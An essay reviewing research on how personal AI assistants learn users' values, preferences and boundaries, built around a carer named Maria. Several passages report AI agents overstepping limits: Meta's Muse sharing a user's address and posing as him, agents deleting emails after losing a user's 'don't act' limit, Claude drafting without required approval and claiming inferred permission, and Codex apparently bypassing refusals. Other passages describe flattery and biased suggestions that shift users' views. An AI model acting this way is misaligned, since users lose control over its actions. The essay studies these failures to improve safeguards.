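*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in all, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, and the suggestions had more effect than reading ready-made arguments. The researchers think this is because people were in effect writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they think. An interview also asks people to put a view into words, sometimes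 just after the model has suggested one.

People also change simple judgements when an AI system disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw 12 faces, said whether they looked more sad or more happy on the whole, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials in which the system disagreed, and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

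*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied how the influence works, using logs of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews in which 19 people watched replays of their own sessions. The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had finished thinking. Much of the work then became reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and writers went on to develop ideas the assistant had introduced. Topics from the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essays, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly.

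These experiments did not directly test interviews. The researchers made the assistants one-sided on purpose, and Bhat and colleagues used a model based on GPT-3. An interviewer that asks Maria what she pays attention to isn't arguing for anything, and Li, Tamkin and colleagues saw no overall shift in people's views after a chatbot questioned them. But Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. If an interviewer's examples of care are mostly about falls, Maria will probably talk about falls. Bhat and colleagues also cite studies in which chatbots were good at changing people's minds on contentious issues.

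### Can the design limit the influence?

Users can edit the card as a safeguard. This catches plain errors, and a card is short enough to check in a minute. However, the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study could also edit everything, so they felt fully in control while the assistant influenced their essays. Polished wording may make omissions harder to notice. AI models tend towards particular words and tones, as *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes, and a card may sound surer than the person who approves it. Maria might well accept "Running his own day" when she mostly meant that she dreads being the one who tells her father no.

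In the trial, most participants probably never saw the card that GPT-4 drafted for them. If the program classified a draft as matching an existing card, it showed the participant the existing one instead. About 485 people reached a card and the final network had only 85 cards, so this must have happened about four times out of five. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% felt the shared card represented them well, which supports the matching but doesn't show whether people would have preferred their own version.

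Neutral prompts would also help. The interviewer can ask for the person's view before offering any ideas, as Blair and colleagues' system does when it collects comments on the recordings. The values-card chatbot asked mostly open questions, but its summaries of people's answers were less neutral. When the Christian participant said that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice, it replied that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection". This described her new view as a liking for changing one's mind.

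Offering more than one interpretation may be better still, because a person who has to choose between two can't simply agree. Maria could see one card about her father running his own day and another about not wanting to be his warden, with space to write her own. This would limit the interviewer's influence but not remove it. When people in Kim and colleagues' study acted on a preference, they usually picked one of the alternatives already on the page.

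Neither team measured how far its interviewer had moved people's views, though a simple experiment could do so. Half the participants would talk to an interviewer that suggests one set of considerations, and half to one that suggests a different set. Any systematic difference between the two groups' cards or labels would then be due to the interviewer.

Some influence may be welcome. If a friend asks Maria whether she has talked to her father about the camera, the question may change her mind, and she may be glad of it. Blair and colleagues treat such changes as a benefit, since their system is meant to help people clarify what they value. It matters whether Maria would still hold the new view after thinking about it on her own, but an interview that ends when she says yes can't test that. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open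 research question.

### Starting from what went wrong

Both systems ask about a value or a difficult question before anything has gone wrong. In everyday use, people often notice a bad reply first and work out later which value was at stake. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied this with 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of moments when a reply didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed why these moments had mattered and what they would like to be able to do about them.

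In their diaries, participants mostly reported practical problems, such as made-up authors and sources, or code that ChatGPT presented as fixed when it still didn't work. One person asked broadly about publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another complained that prompting took longer than drawing a figure by hand would have. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that people experience misalignment less as an abstract ethical violation than as an unexpected reply or a breakdown in the task or the conversation. A few participants reported no misalignment at all.

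The study's design may explain some of this. The diary asked about anything that didn't seem to fit, and someone searching for literature is more likely to come across a fake reference than a serious moral wrong. The researchers also recruited all 12 participants through their own academic networks. Still, one diary entry shows that an ethical problem can first appear as an odd reply. When a participant asked for advice on handling interviewees' distress, the model replied that excluding people in a mental health crisis was inconsistent with the participant's research approach.

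Participants named the values at stake, such as research integrity, care for people and sustainability, only when they discussed the incidents together. Even with a definition of values, examples and a facilitator, they often found it hard to identify the value behind an incident and to turn a value into a feature they would want on the screen.

This suggests that a good time to ask Maria for her reasons is when she corrects the assistant's work. Suppose the assistant writes to a day centre that her father "will attend on Tuesdays", and she changes this to "would like to try Tuesdays". If it asked why, she could explain in one sentence that it's his decision. That would be easier than answering a general question about her values, and would take a few seconds instead of a quarter of an hour. But the assistant would learn only about situations in which it had already made a mistake, so this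 would be a poor way to find out what she thinks of cameras before ordering one.

Some people in the workshops didn't want to be involved in this way. One participant didn't know any tricks for writing better prompts and "wasn't really interested to learn". Several groups thought that not using the model was a legitimate way to protect their values, especially the group that worked with vulnerable people. One participant proposed a daily limit on use, and another proposed a guide that would get people to consider when the model was unlikely to be useful.

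Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part should be optional, and that systems should ask for people's input only when it is likely to make a difference, for example when the stakes are high. They add that users shouldn't become responsible for fixing systems they didn't build. Designers could easily miss the people who opt out. If Maria decides to write to her father herself, the assistant's log will contain fewer letters, but no complaint or reason.

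## Boundaries: what the system must not do

A boundary removes options before the assistant starts weighing them, whereas a preference helps it choose among options and can be outweighed by a large enough gain elsewhere. Maria, for example, doesn't want the assistant to write to her brother. An interview may reveal why, but she wants the assistant to follow the rule regardless of what it thinks of her reasons.

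### Ruling out and weighing

Suppose the clinic asks for her father's old medical records. Her brother has copies, a hospital records office has the originals, and Maria could search her father's cupboards herself. The assistant rates each option by the minutes it would save her. If it has stored "never write to my brother" as a strong dislike, it might subtract 100 minutes from any option that breaks the ban:

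| Option | Minutes saved | Score with a strong dislike | Score with a boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write to her brother | 180 | 80 | Not available |
| Write to the records office | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Leave it to Maria | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the dislike, the assistant writes to her brother, because 80 beats 60. With the boundary, it writes to the records office.

Making a dislike stronger doesn't turn it into a boundary. A penalty of 1,000 minutes would be enough here, but anything that saved Maria three working days would outweigh it. An infinite penalty could never be outweighed, but it would rule out far too much. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a cousin will forward a message to her brother would carry an infinite expected penalty, so the assistant couldn't write to the cousin or to anyone else who knows him. A boundary on the assistant's own messages to her brother avoids this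 problem, but if Maria also wants to keep news from reaching him through the cousin, she has to say so.

Users can't set a boundary by clicking on the options they prefer. A reward model gives a very low score to an option that loses every comparison, but other advantages can still make up for that score.

Boundaries can also rule out every option. If the records office has lost the file and Maria has told the assistant to leave her father's cupboards alone, the assistant has no way left to get the records. A system that only weighs options can always pick the best one, but a system with boundaries needs a rule for when none is left. The sensible rule is to stop and tell her.

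### How firm is "never"?

Psychologists call a value "protected" if a person says that no benefit is large enough to justify sacrificing it. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven small experiments, mostly with students, that tested how seriously people mean this.

In the first, an interviewer read out 13 situations to 50 students, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might change their minds. They thought of some for about half of their protected answers but withdrew only about 10% of them.

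Writing down an exception had more effect in a later experiment with 63 people. When participants had to do this for only half of the issues, the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on those issues and hardly changed on the others.

People could still choose when protected values conflicted. In another experiment, 52 people imagined that they were the US president and had to cut one of two government programmes. When they had called both programmes protected, they chose between them much as they did between unprotected ones, and in 66% of cases they called neither cut morally wrong. But they said that "choices like this can always be avoided" about twice as often when both programmes were protected (23%, against 12%).

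People also made exceptions to their refusals when the risk was small. In an experiment about genetically engineered wheat, some participants said the wheat was unacceptable if it caused any harm of a certain kind, such as the extinction of a wild plant. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they still approved the wheat in 43% of cases. When the chance was one in ten, they approved it in about 8%.

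Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". "Weakly" seems too harsh, since most of the protected answers survived the challenge. The interviewer in the first experiment had made it easy for the students to back down by suggesting that some of their answers "were not really protected values". People who accept a one-in-ten-million risk may do so partly because they treat it as zero, but that can't be the only reason, because in the last experiment people were also more willing to accept one instance of a harm than 125.

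Finding an exception to a protected value is different from naming a price for it. In the second of these experiments, the exceptions people found were mostly like for like, such as losing some species to save more. Likewise, Maria's ban can have an exception for emergencies without becoming a preference.

Baron and Leshner were also thinking of public policy, where one person's infinite value would outweigh everyone else's in an average. The burden of Maria's ban falls mostly on Maria, so her assistant has much less reason to talk her out of it. The assistant could usefully ask her once, when she sets the ban, whether there are any exceptions. Asking again every time the ban was inconvenient would wear her down.

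### A sentence in chat is a request

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Muse agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb wasn't there. According to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, Robb then typed a limit into the chat: "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." Muse apologized.

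An agent's apology doesn't show that the software now works differently. A sentence in chat, like a line in a stored profile, is only part of what the model reads. The agent can still do what the sentence forbids, and there may be no other program checking for this.

A user's stated limit can also get lost in a long conversation. A model can read only so much text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied how this affects users' limits, after a report that an agent had deleted a woman's emails although she had told it to "confirm before acting". They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software summarised the conversation. When the researchers then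 sent a message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the limit.

When the researchers repeated the limit after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In a larger test, the summarising programs kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Stronger wording helped a little. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share from 9% to 22% with one program. Most of the programs used small open models, but even GPT-5.4-mini, which did best, kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the test.

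Wang and colleagues suggest using a second model to copy each limit the user types into a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. With this list, more than 90% of the limits survived, and the model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. An error rate of about one in twenty would be acceptable for Maria's preference for short messages, but too high for her ban.

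### Allow, ask or never

Limits are firmer when ordinary software checks each action before it runs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set such limits, and reports on trials of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 12 of the 21, ordinary code or the user decides whether an action is allowed, so the limit doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

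Commercial agents usually offer a few fixed settings. The Claude chatbot had three for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Maria could use settings like these to stop the assistant from sending any email, but not to block only emails to her brother. Three of the 21 proposals would let her write a detailed rule, but she would need to learn a special format or write code. Six accept rules in plain language, but four of those use an AI model to translate them into rules the system can apply, and the translation may be wrong.

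The middle setting, "Needs approval", didn't always work. When Michael and Roesner chose it for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and its log recorded that the step needed no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They saw this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so both may work differently now.

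A limit is also no use if the system never asks about it. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She was sure she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta called such cases isolated and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

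Even a careful check can miss a violation if it covers only one action at a time. Suppose Maria lets the assistant add people to the family calendar and enter appointments. On Monday it adds her brother. On Tuesday it enters her father's hospital appointment, and the calendar program automatically emails her brother. Maria allowed both steps, but together they break her ban. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect.

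### Yan's comparison of three designs

It seems natural to expect that people who write their own rules will be better protected than people who just answer pop-ups. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. They all supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox and prepared a trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 belonged to the tasks it had to do, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them:

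- calling the airport to confirm the flight;
- adding $12 travel insurance;
- buying a $25 lounge pass;
- permanently deleting an old timesheet;
- reading recent bank transactions;
- reading private messages;
- posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and leaving ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each, they chose between "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

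| | Approved each action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with the AI reviewer. The first difference is fairly solid, but the second was not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the requested actions, and the people who wrote rules didn't feel significantly less in control than the others.

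So many unrequested actions ran because most of the participants' rules were "ask" rules, and they approved most of the actions they were asked about. The 35 people wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Each person faced seven unrequested actions, for a total of 245. The "never" rules stopped 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. In total, 148 unrequested actions ran.

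### Preference and commitment

Yan concludes that a preference is not yet a commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" on a settings page wants to decide case by case, but hasn't decided any of the cases yet. The setting blocks nothing by itself, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

The study's own figures suggest that most people who chose "ask" meant it. Before the simulated day, everyone had judged two examples in each category. The answers of the people who went on to write rules fall into three groups:

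| Answers to the two examples | Cases | Became an "ask" rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ask me first" both times | 52 | 51 |
| Different answers | 66 | 53 |
| "Never" both times or "do it automatically" both times | 22 | 10 |

In the first two rows, "ask" is a fair record of what people had said. The last row is the only one in which people had a settled answer but failed to turn it into a rule, and that happened in fewer than half of the cases.

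Participants were more permissive once the requests arrived. Of the unrequested actions that "ask" rules sent to them for approval, 56 matched an example to which they had earlier said "never". They approved 24 of these. The researchers didn't ask why, but some participants may have had good reasons, because an old timesheet seems less precious than "an old record of yours".

The categories were broad, which gave people a reason to choose "ask". "Send or publish" covered both a reply to a dinner host and a public post about being away from home, so "never" would have blocked useful actions. The 16 "never" rules stopped 11 requested actions. However, 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where both examples they had judged were things the assistant hadn't been told to do. More specific rules might have led to more commitment, but Yan didn't test any.

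The day was also imaginary. People may not mind a $12 insurance policy when the money isn't theirs, and might refuse it in real life. But all three groups had the same imaginary money, so this can't easily explain the gap between them.

The study compared whole designs, so it can't show which part made the difference. The people who wrote rules approved unrequested actions more readily, and Yan points out that they saw only the actions their rules hadn't already settled. This doesn't explain the gap, because the 40% in the first table counts all seven actions for everyone, including those that "never" rules blocked. People may have felt protected by their rules and looked less closely at each request, but that is a guess.

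It's also debatable whether blocking more is better, since blocking actions people want doesn't protect them. "Unrequested" meant outside the assigned task, and all 31 rule-writers whose rules required their approval for the call to the airport approved it. Yan also measured agreement with what participants had said beforehand they wanted, and found no clear difference between the rules and the AI reviewer.

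Some of the people who wrote rules joined later and were not randomly assigned. Yan repeated the analysis with only the randomly assigned participants, 16 of whom wrote rules, and the gap between writing rules and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

A "never" rule works only if the software recognises the forbidden action. The study used fixed categories that Yan had checked, but Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as "spend" or "delete". In a simulation, a "never" rule based on this sorting failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Blocking a single email address is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation.

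### Why people say yes

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 to learn why people approve agents' requests. The participants know far more about the systems than Maria does and were reporting on their own behavior, so the study probably overstates how carefully people read requests.

Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. About a fifth approve by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful checking defeats the point of using an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours left before a deadline, did not read the requests.

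Fatigue doesn't fit Yan's results well, because the people who had to answer the most requests approved the smallest share of the unrequested actions. But two minutes of clicking may be too short for fatigue to set in, and fatigue is still a plausible reason for approving things in daily use.

In the survey, 62% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. An assistant like Maria's needs email to do its job, so she has to set limits on how it uses access that many of these practitioners would never grant.

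The interviews also showed that "deny" is ambiguous. One person refused several requests while fixing a program with OpenAI's Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. If Maria refuses to let the assistant email her brother, it might message him on WhatsApp instead. She would want to refuse any contact with him, and an approval screen could offer that option alongside refusing the one email.

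Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may come from habit or hurry. Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from them, for example by offering Maria an "allow" rule for the pharmacist after she has approved several messages to him. The two ideas are compatible if she has to confirm the rule, though she may do that out of habit or hurry too. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, so that she can cancel them without approving each one. That would suit a calendar entry but not a message to her brother, who may read it before she does.

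### Limits on topics and memory

Some boundaries concern what an assistant brings up. Brian Del Rosario, the software engineer, told his chatbot that he hadn't wanted its opinion on his divorce "at every chance". According to the Hindustan Times, he said that the chatbot "wouldn't let go of it". It also brought up his diet when he wanted restaurant tips for a trip on which he didn't intend to diet.

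Deleting the fact would have been the wrong remedy, because the chatbot might have put his wife back into the travel plans. He wanted it to take the divorce into account when planning trips and not bring it up otherwise. Most settings that companies offer work differently. Users can turn memory off or open a temporary chat for sensitive subjects. Google says that users can also keep personalisation on and block specific information from coming up again, which is closer to what he wanted.

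A topic is harder to block than an email address. A filter for the word "divorce" would miss a remark that Del Rosario must be stretched thin after such a difficult year. Keeping the fact from the model whenever it isn't needed is safer. He now does this by using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive, so the chatbot that helps with his work can't bring up a divorce he has never mentioned to it.

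Users have to set boundaries on data early. In Sataua's article, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. Users of OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can stop them from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received.

Maria has a boundary of this kind too. The assistant needs to know that her father is incontinent, because it orders his supplies, but she doesn't want it to tell the day centre, the neighbours or the cousin who drives him to church. If she banned the topic entirely, the assistant couldn't order the supplies, and if she banned messages to those people, it couldn't arrange his lifts. She needs a rule that lets it use the fact only for ordering supplies. The simplest way to enforce this is to leave the fact out of what the model reads when it writes to those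 people. She might not think to ask for this until she sees his condition mentioned in a draft to the day centre.

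## How to tell whether the answers were understood

By now Maria's assistant holds a rule about her brother, a note that she likes short, frank messages and a card about her father's independence. There are four ways to check whether these records reflect what she meant:

| Test | What to check | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Does she give the same answer when asked again later? | She may misread the question the same way each time |
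| Prediction | Does the record foretell choices it wasn't built from? | Her choices may come from habit, or from a weakness she regrets |
| Endorsement | Does she accept the record, or the behaviour that results, as hers? | She may accept almost anything plausible |
| Conduct | Does the assistant act accordingly in real use? | It may behave well only because no hard case has come up |

### How stability limits prediction

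In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had compared pairs of AI replies judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that developers who record only which reply won lose information about which preferences will last. Ratings of single replies can vary more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there!", 10, 50 and 100 at different times.

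Inconsistent answers limit how well any record of them can predict new ones. If Maria gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each reply is independent of the last, a model that always predicts her usual answer will match a new reply 86% of the time. No model can do better unless it also accounts for what makes her waver, such as a bad night.

If a user choosing between two options gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her replies to the same question agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). A model that matches her replies 80% of the time therefore predicts her next answer better than her last answer does. This is possible because the model can average over many replies, whereas her last answer may have been an unusual one.

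Researchers normally observe the agreement between two sittings, r, and must calculate the limit from it. If every question is equally hard for her, the limit is (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2, so agreement of 76% gives a limit of 86%. If some questions are harder than others, the limit is lower. For example, if she always gives the same answer to half of them and chooses between the two options at random on the rest, her two sittings agree 75% of the time, and the best possible model also scores 75%. So the limit lies between r and the formula's result. For the ten people above, that means roughly 68% to 80%, ignoring that they could also call two replies "about the same".

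How good a score is depends on the limit. With two options and a limit of 86%, a record that is right 68% of the time is halfway between guessing (50%) and the best possible score.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a simulated user predicts people's favourite models with how consistent people are themselves. Two years after the original study, 530 people from the PRISM dataset returned, and each talked to four models side by side. They ranked the models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o played each person, using a written profile and that person's conversations. It picked the right favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But people gave their rankings and ratings in the same session, so the 68.8% doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same favourite a week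 later.

A stable answer can still be a poor record of what someone values. If Maria always taps the left draft because her thumb is there, she will pass every repeat test that keeps the drafts in the same positions. A changed answer isn't always a mistake either, since she may have good reasons to want gentler messages after her father's stroke. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney-allocation questions with 404 people and asked whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. They think it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was just tired.

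### What stated priorities predict

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested prediction with the original PRISM data. Before talking to any model, 1,396 participants had used sliders to show how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated replies from 21 models.

A statistical model of the average person ranked pairs of replies in the same order as the participant 65.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding the participant's own priorities, and none gave a detectable improvement. Personal information of any kind improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model of the average person, still with no personal information, improved it by 1.11 points.

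The sliders carried some information, since people who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer replies from models that other participants saw as strong on it. But they didn't favour replies with the measurable features the researchers had matched to that quality, such as numbers and names for "factual and informative". The feature most strongly linked to ratings was length, which the survey hadn't asked about.

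Concrete requests gave the researchers more information. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later replies, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Chen and colleagues identified these requests with word rules that missed around four in five, so the real link could be stronger or weaker. For Maria, this means "keep it under 80 words" probably gives an assistant more information than a high score for "clear communication".

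People's tastes may differ even though personal information brought only tiny gains. In the researchers' fitted model, people differed steadily in how much they liked longer replies. If those tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies. But the typical participant had only six conversations, and estimates of the same person's taste from two halves of those conversations were almost unrelated (correlation 0.02). Chen and colleagues simulated people whose steady tastes differed as much as the model estimated and got correlations nearly as low, so six conversations are probably too few to measure one person's taste. The replies were also short because the AI models were told to stay under 50 words, and a preference for 70 words over 40 may not extend to long reports.

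### How easily people accept a record

Showing people the record of their answers and asking whether it is right can also be a weak check. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice on a second page. Four times per person, the second page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

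One participant picked a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The second page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

These people had no stake in the texts and couldn't see the two replies side by side. Earlier experiments of this kind with moral attitudes had detection rates of a third to a half. Maria would surely notice an entry telling the assistant to write to her brother, but she might not notice that "frank" had become "direct but warm". Wu also cites studies in which the swaps changed people's later preferences, including how they intended to vote. If that happens with an assistant's records, a wrong entry could become accurate because Maria had read and accepted it.

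In the PRISM-X study, 92% of participants agreed that a statement of their preferences they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted, though 46.8% edited it when they had the chance. Agreement with their own words is better evidence than agreement with a machine's summary, but it is still easier to agree with an old text than to write the same thing again.

A user's endorsement of a summary is the weakest evidence of understanding when the summary would suit anybody. PRISM participants rated the importance of helpful answers at 90 out of 100 on average and factual ones at 89. A profile such as "You want accurate, helpful answers and care deeply about the people close to you" would please nearly all of them and predict nothing about how they differ. A stricter test would be to show Maria her own summary and a stranger's and ask which is hers. If she can't tell, her approval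 is little evidence that the system understood her answers.

### A scale for feeling understood

In October 2026, Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, a questionnaire that measures whether people feel an AI agent reflects their values. They started with 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires about working with AI systems, reworded them to fit any agent, and cut them to 274. Seven researchers then judged how relevant each statement was, and 106 remained.

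About 600 English-speaking people from the US and the UK watched or read one of six scenarios, such as a self-driving car or a medical care robot, and rated all 106 statements. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds statements that people answer in similar ways, to reduce these to 15 statements in two groups. They dropped two more based on a second sample of about 260 people. Of the remaining 13, eight concern understanding (the agent "can put itself in my shoes") and five concern behaviour (it "led me away from what I wanted"). There is also a six-item short form.

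People who trusted the agent more gave it higher scores for both behaviour and understanding (correlations of about 0.6), and people who found it creepier gave it lower scores (about −0.5). Scores had little to do with a general liking for technology. The scale also separated good agents from bad ones in a comparison involving 658 people. Some saw a car wait for oncoming traffic before turning left, and others saw one take the turn riskily. Some read about a travel agent that planned a trip to London, and others read about one that confused London with London, Ontario. Behaviour scores for the good and bad agents differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the cars and 0.96 for the travel agents, but understanding scores differed by only 0.24 and 0.45.

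The two parts may be less distinct than they look, because all five behaviour statements are negative, all eight understanding statements are positive, and people often answer negative statements differently regardless of content. The two scores responded very differently in the car comparison, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. Participants also judged scenes from a video or a text rather than an agent that had worked for them.

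Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that the scale measures endorsement. They warn that a system trained to score higher on it may learn to appear understanding, and they recommend also using measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. An assistant might score well by telling Maria that it admired her respect for her father's independence, even if it ordered the kitchen camera that same week.

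### Checking what the assistant does

An assistant can hold a correct record and still act against it, as the email agents did when a summary left out the user's limit. It can also follow a record and produce replies that people like less than those it would give without one. In the PRISM-X study, one of the four models had information about the participant in its prompt. For some people this was only facts such as age and gender, and for others it included a summary of their stated wishes and past ratings. Participants preferred this model's first reply in 17.7% of trials, against 22.0% for the same kind of model without the information. Much of the gap came from its shorter replies. Participants chose a model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, and one that also learned from the individual's ratings 31.8% of the time.

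An assistant can behave well without mentioning what it knows. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of companion chatbot users, describes a role-play character who put the user's hand in his pocket, a familiar gesture between them, without saying he remembered it.

Maria can test the rule about her brother by trying to get the assistant to break it, but she can't test its respect for her father's independence that way. She would have to judge particular cases, such as the camera or the taxi account, so for values the conduct test still depends on her endorsement. Good conduct is also weak evidence about rare events, since an assistant that has never written to her brother may never have had a reason to.

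### When the tests disagree

Suppose the assistant notices that late at night Maria picks the draft that tells her she is doing everything right. An entry such as "prefers reassurance after 10 p.m." would predict her choices well, but she rejects it because she wants to be told if she has missed a prescription, whatever the hour.

When Kirk and colleagues compared replies of similar length, the more flattering ones got higher ratings, and models tuned on people's ratings became more flattering. So a developer who optimises for observed choices may get a system that many users would reject if they saw the pattern written down.

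The main argument for observed choices is that people are bad at saying what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between lotteries with real money at stake, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their next 13 choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. Two of the earlier choices were as useful for prediction as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead of the participants, they predicted about as well as the choices, which suggests that the problem was what participants wrote, not the use of written instructions.

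The three-point gap comes to less than half a question per person. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which favours predictions based on past choices. Three choices between care agencies wouldn't tell an assistant much about a kitchen camera. About half of the participants were easier to predict from their choices, a quarter from their instructions, and a quarter equally well from either. When participants chose which of the two agents should act for them, they were not reliably better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

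There are several arguments for giving priority to what people say. A statement can cover situations that have never come up, whereas a choice shows only which of the available options someone took. People can also reconsider a statement before it takes effect. And they seem to prefer being asked. In the PRISM-X study, participants gave methods based on explicit input, such as ratings or stated wishes, an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer things without asking, for instance from chat history or psychological traits.

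"Observed preference" also covers several measures that don't agree with each other. In the same study, people's ratings and their bids (the amount they said they would pay) picked the same favourite model 72% of the time. Their ratings, rankings and bids matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30 to 39% of the time. Behaviour doesn't always show preference, since someone might write most to a model that annoys them.

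I think whether to rely on the entry about reassurance or on Maria's rejection of it should depend on the purpose. The entry is better for forecasting her next tap. Her rejection should normally take priority in deciding how the assistant treats her, since the assistant is acting for her and she lives with the results. The entry could still be true, so the assistant could bring it up once and ask what she would like it to do on late evenings. Her choices are a good enough guide to details she has never thought about, such as date formats. A past choice should never cancel a boundary on its own, because letting one message through isn't the same as lifting the ban.

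When the written instructions and the past choices implied different lottery choices, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Reading and correcting the record

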